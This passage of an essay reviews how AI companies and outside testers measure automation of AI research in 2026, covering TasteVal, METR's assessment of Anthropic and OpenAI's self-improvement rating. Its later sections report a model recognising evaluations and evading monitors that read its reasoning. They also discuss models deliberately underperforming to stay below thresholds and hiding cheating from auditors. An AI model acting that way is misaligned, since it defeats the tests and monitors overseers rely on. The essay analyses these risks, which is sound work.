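Several of the paper's authors later gave AI development much more attention than the single table row it has in the paper. In May 2026, Clark wrote an essay on systems that train a more powerful successor with no human involved. He put the chance of this at roughly 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027, based mainly on trends in benchmark scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Those trends are evidence that models are getting better at the parts of research that people can score, but weaker evidence about the rest, such as choosing which experiments are worth running.

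A month later Clark and Marina Favaro published Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which argues that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. If a system can build its own successor, how people secure it, monitor it and shape its behaviour matters much more. Fortune (2026) described the essay as urging an industrywide pause, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

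Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and led *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In it, a fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Each generation of agents helps build a better one, a repeated process that the 2023 entry left out.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), whose senior author was Anderljung, proposes ways for companies and governments to track how much of AI research is automated. For the dangers, which include destructive capabilities arriving sooner and people losing control of AI systems, it cites work by Bengio and others published after Shevlane et al. (2023). Its central idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and researchers would have more time to check them. It could also widen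 the gap if companies employ fewer researchers and those who remain no longer understand the code. Chan and colleagues also warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because it is harder to measure whether a system has become safer, especially if the system hides its misbehaviour.

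## Testing for the capability and what companies have reported

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues could not point to a test for AI development. Since then, companies and outside testers have given models AI research tasks and scored the results, and have checked whether AI companies that use the models are making faster progress.

### Tests on research tasks

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, was one of the first tests to compare models with people on AI research. It has seven tasks, such as making code for AI chips run faster. 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts as a baseline. When both had two hours, the best models scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time. They scored slightly higher than the models at eight hours, and about twice as high when both had 32 hours in total.

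Those models date from late 2024. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports that by October 2026, AI agents were approaching the cost-effectiveness of expert researchers on optimisation tasks similar to those in frontier research.

Outside testers also use such tasks to check models before release. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

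Most research tasks require both coding skill and judgement about what to try, and TasteVal separates the two. The model under test acts as a researcher and describes experiments in words. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single AI chip and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the attempt has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

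Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model scores 2.

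Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best experts, though by an uncertain margin. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

The trend is harder to interpret because efficiency and quality have improved at different rates. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency, meaning how little computing they need to reach a given standard, has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has kept doubling only about every 15 months. The efficiency gain matters a lot if a company's research is limited by a shortage of chips, but less if it is limited by a lack of good ideas.

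Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no newly invented component in any of them. Most of the better submissions combined published methods. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so the tasks may not require any. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether models could invent something.

A more worrying limitation is that each task comes with a quick and reliable way to score progress, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figure probably understates how the model would compare with experts who could not.

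TasteVal also gives the model a problem, whereas researchers have to choose one. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers published by people in four areas of AI research. The agents fell well short of the human communities, mainly because they were poor at turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. However, this method penalises good ideas that no human pursued.

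In Anthropic's TASTE test, models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Models still did worse than human researchers, but Anthropic estimated that researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, so the test partly measures opinion.

### Why faster tasks may not mean equally fast progress

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work in a research project five times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 52, with 40 days for the unchanged part and 12 for the faster part, so it runs about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would run only 2.5 times as fast. The unchanged part might consist of waiting for experiments to finish, or deciding which ones to run.

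Counts of output can mislead. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and said that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's post about this figure, one reader considered a case in which half the work is not coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that other work. Even instant coding could then only double the output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that much of the new code did not need its usual share of the other work, perhaps because engineers were trying out ideas they would previously have dropped.

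People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are not reliable either. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026, but calls its newer data very weak evidence for how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

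Measuring a company's overall rate of progress avoids some of these problems because it includes the slow parts of research as well as the fast ones. This also supports Google DeepMind's practice of using its own rate as evidence. But progress can speed up for other reasons, such as more chips or more staff, so somebody has to work out how much of the change is due to AI.

### What the companies reported in 2026

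Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The two findings are compatible, as the sum above shows. Google put them in its chapter on loss of control rather than the one on misuse.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

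This estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

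When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The 80% estimate is the weakest part of the case because it depends on METR's guess about what would have happened without AI. If it is right, Anthropic's models were already contributing substantially to the development of their successors.

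Anthropic had presented a more cautious picture in August. Its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

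On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. The declaration came in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling of progress. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. Declaring early gives the company more time to prepare safeguards, which is the purpose of a threshold, but it depends on a forecast that outsiders cannot easily check.

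A week later, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement. It placed Sol, the model it launched alongside Astra, below that level. OpenAI used some of its self-improvement tests to assess the High level and others only for information. The rating concerns how useful Astra is to OpenAI's researchers, not how fast the company's research moves as a whole.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing Astra as the first model it was "deploying externally" at this level. The wording leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had reached the level earlier. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents closely, gave OpenAI credit for admitting the result. He noted that the company had increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he did not expect these to be enough when it mattered most.

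### Comparing the results

These results measure different things against different baselines, so they don't support a ranking with Google at the bottom and Anthropic or OpenAI at the top.

| Result | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google, no significant acceleration | AI research from start to finish | Progress without significant acceleration |
| METR, about 2 times | Improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
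| Anthropic, threshold met | Expected speed of AI progress | Average pace from 2018 to 2024 |
| OpenAI, High | Usefulness to OpenAI's researchers | A mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, 2.3 times | Efficient use of computing in experiments | The best human attempt at each task |

TasteVal's figure of 2.3 compares a model with people, while METR's figure of about 2 compares a company with its own past, so the two aren't directly comparable. A model could be 2.3 times as efficient as an expert at designing experiments and still hardly speed up a company whose researchers spend most of their time on other work. A company could also double its pace with a model worse than its experts, if the model were cheap enough to run thousands of experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

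Even the two figures for Anthropic use different baselines. Doubling the pace of progress from March 2024 to October 2025 would take Anthropic well past its threshold if that pace was faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, but might not be enough if it was slower. METR's figure also covers only tasks with clear goals, whereas the threshold is about AI progress as a whole.

Google's and METR's findings are compatible, because research can accelerate at one company and not at another. A useful comparison would need the same test at each company, the same starting date, and an agreed way to separate AI's contribution from that of chips and staff.

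### Hidden abilities and models that recognise tests

Shevlane and colleagues warned that testers might miss abilities that a model already has. In a possible example from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn changed the instructions and software around Opus 5.0 so that it had to keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It began to write down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and became an estimated 38% more efficient. The confidence interval was wide enough to include no improvement, but the change was simple, and a company with more time and money might find better ones. Low scores on research tasks are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do the work.

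High scores can be wrong too, if a model cheats. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, and it flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models, including Opus 5.5 itself. People checked the submissions the auditor flagged, but this would not catch cheating it overlooked. The tasks are secret, which keeps them out of training data. Shevlane and colleagues recommended holding some tests back for this reason, but secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to look for loopholes.

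The paper's warning about models that behave well because they are being tested has become more pressing. Mowshowitz reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. For AI development, the main danger is that a model might deliberately do badly to stay below a threshold. This casts little doubt on Astra's High rating, because a model can't easily fake success at a hard research task. A rating below the threshold, like Sol's, relies more on the assumption that the model tried.

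If a model did badly in tests but worked well for the company's researchers, records of the company's actual progress should still show its research speeding up. The company would notice this only afterwards, however, and by then the model might already have helped to build the next one.

### Trust and redacted evidence

Shevlane and colleagues also feared that people would trust results too much and deploy risky models with a false sense of security. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how this could happen. It drew on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too imprecise, and METR's earlier work had shown that people answer such questions badly. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

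METR had much better evidence for its November assessment, but readers can see only part of it. METR complained that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster.

This is a reasonable concern. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the details could help its rivals do the same and cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to guard against. Shevlane and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem and suggested that developers could tell one another when a model passed a high threshold but withhold the finer details until deployment. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and it had the right to decide what to redact.

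METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but still have to trust METR's judgement about it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same access might have reached a noticeably different figure.
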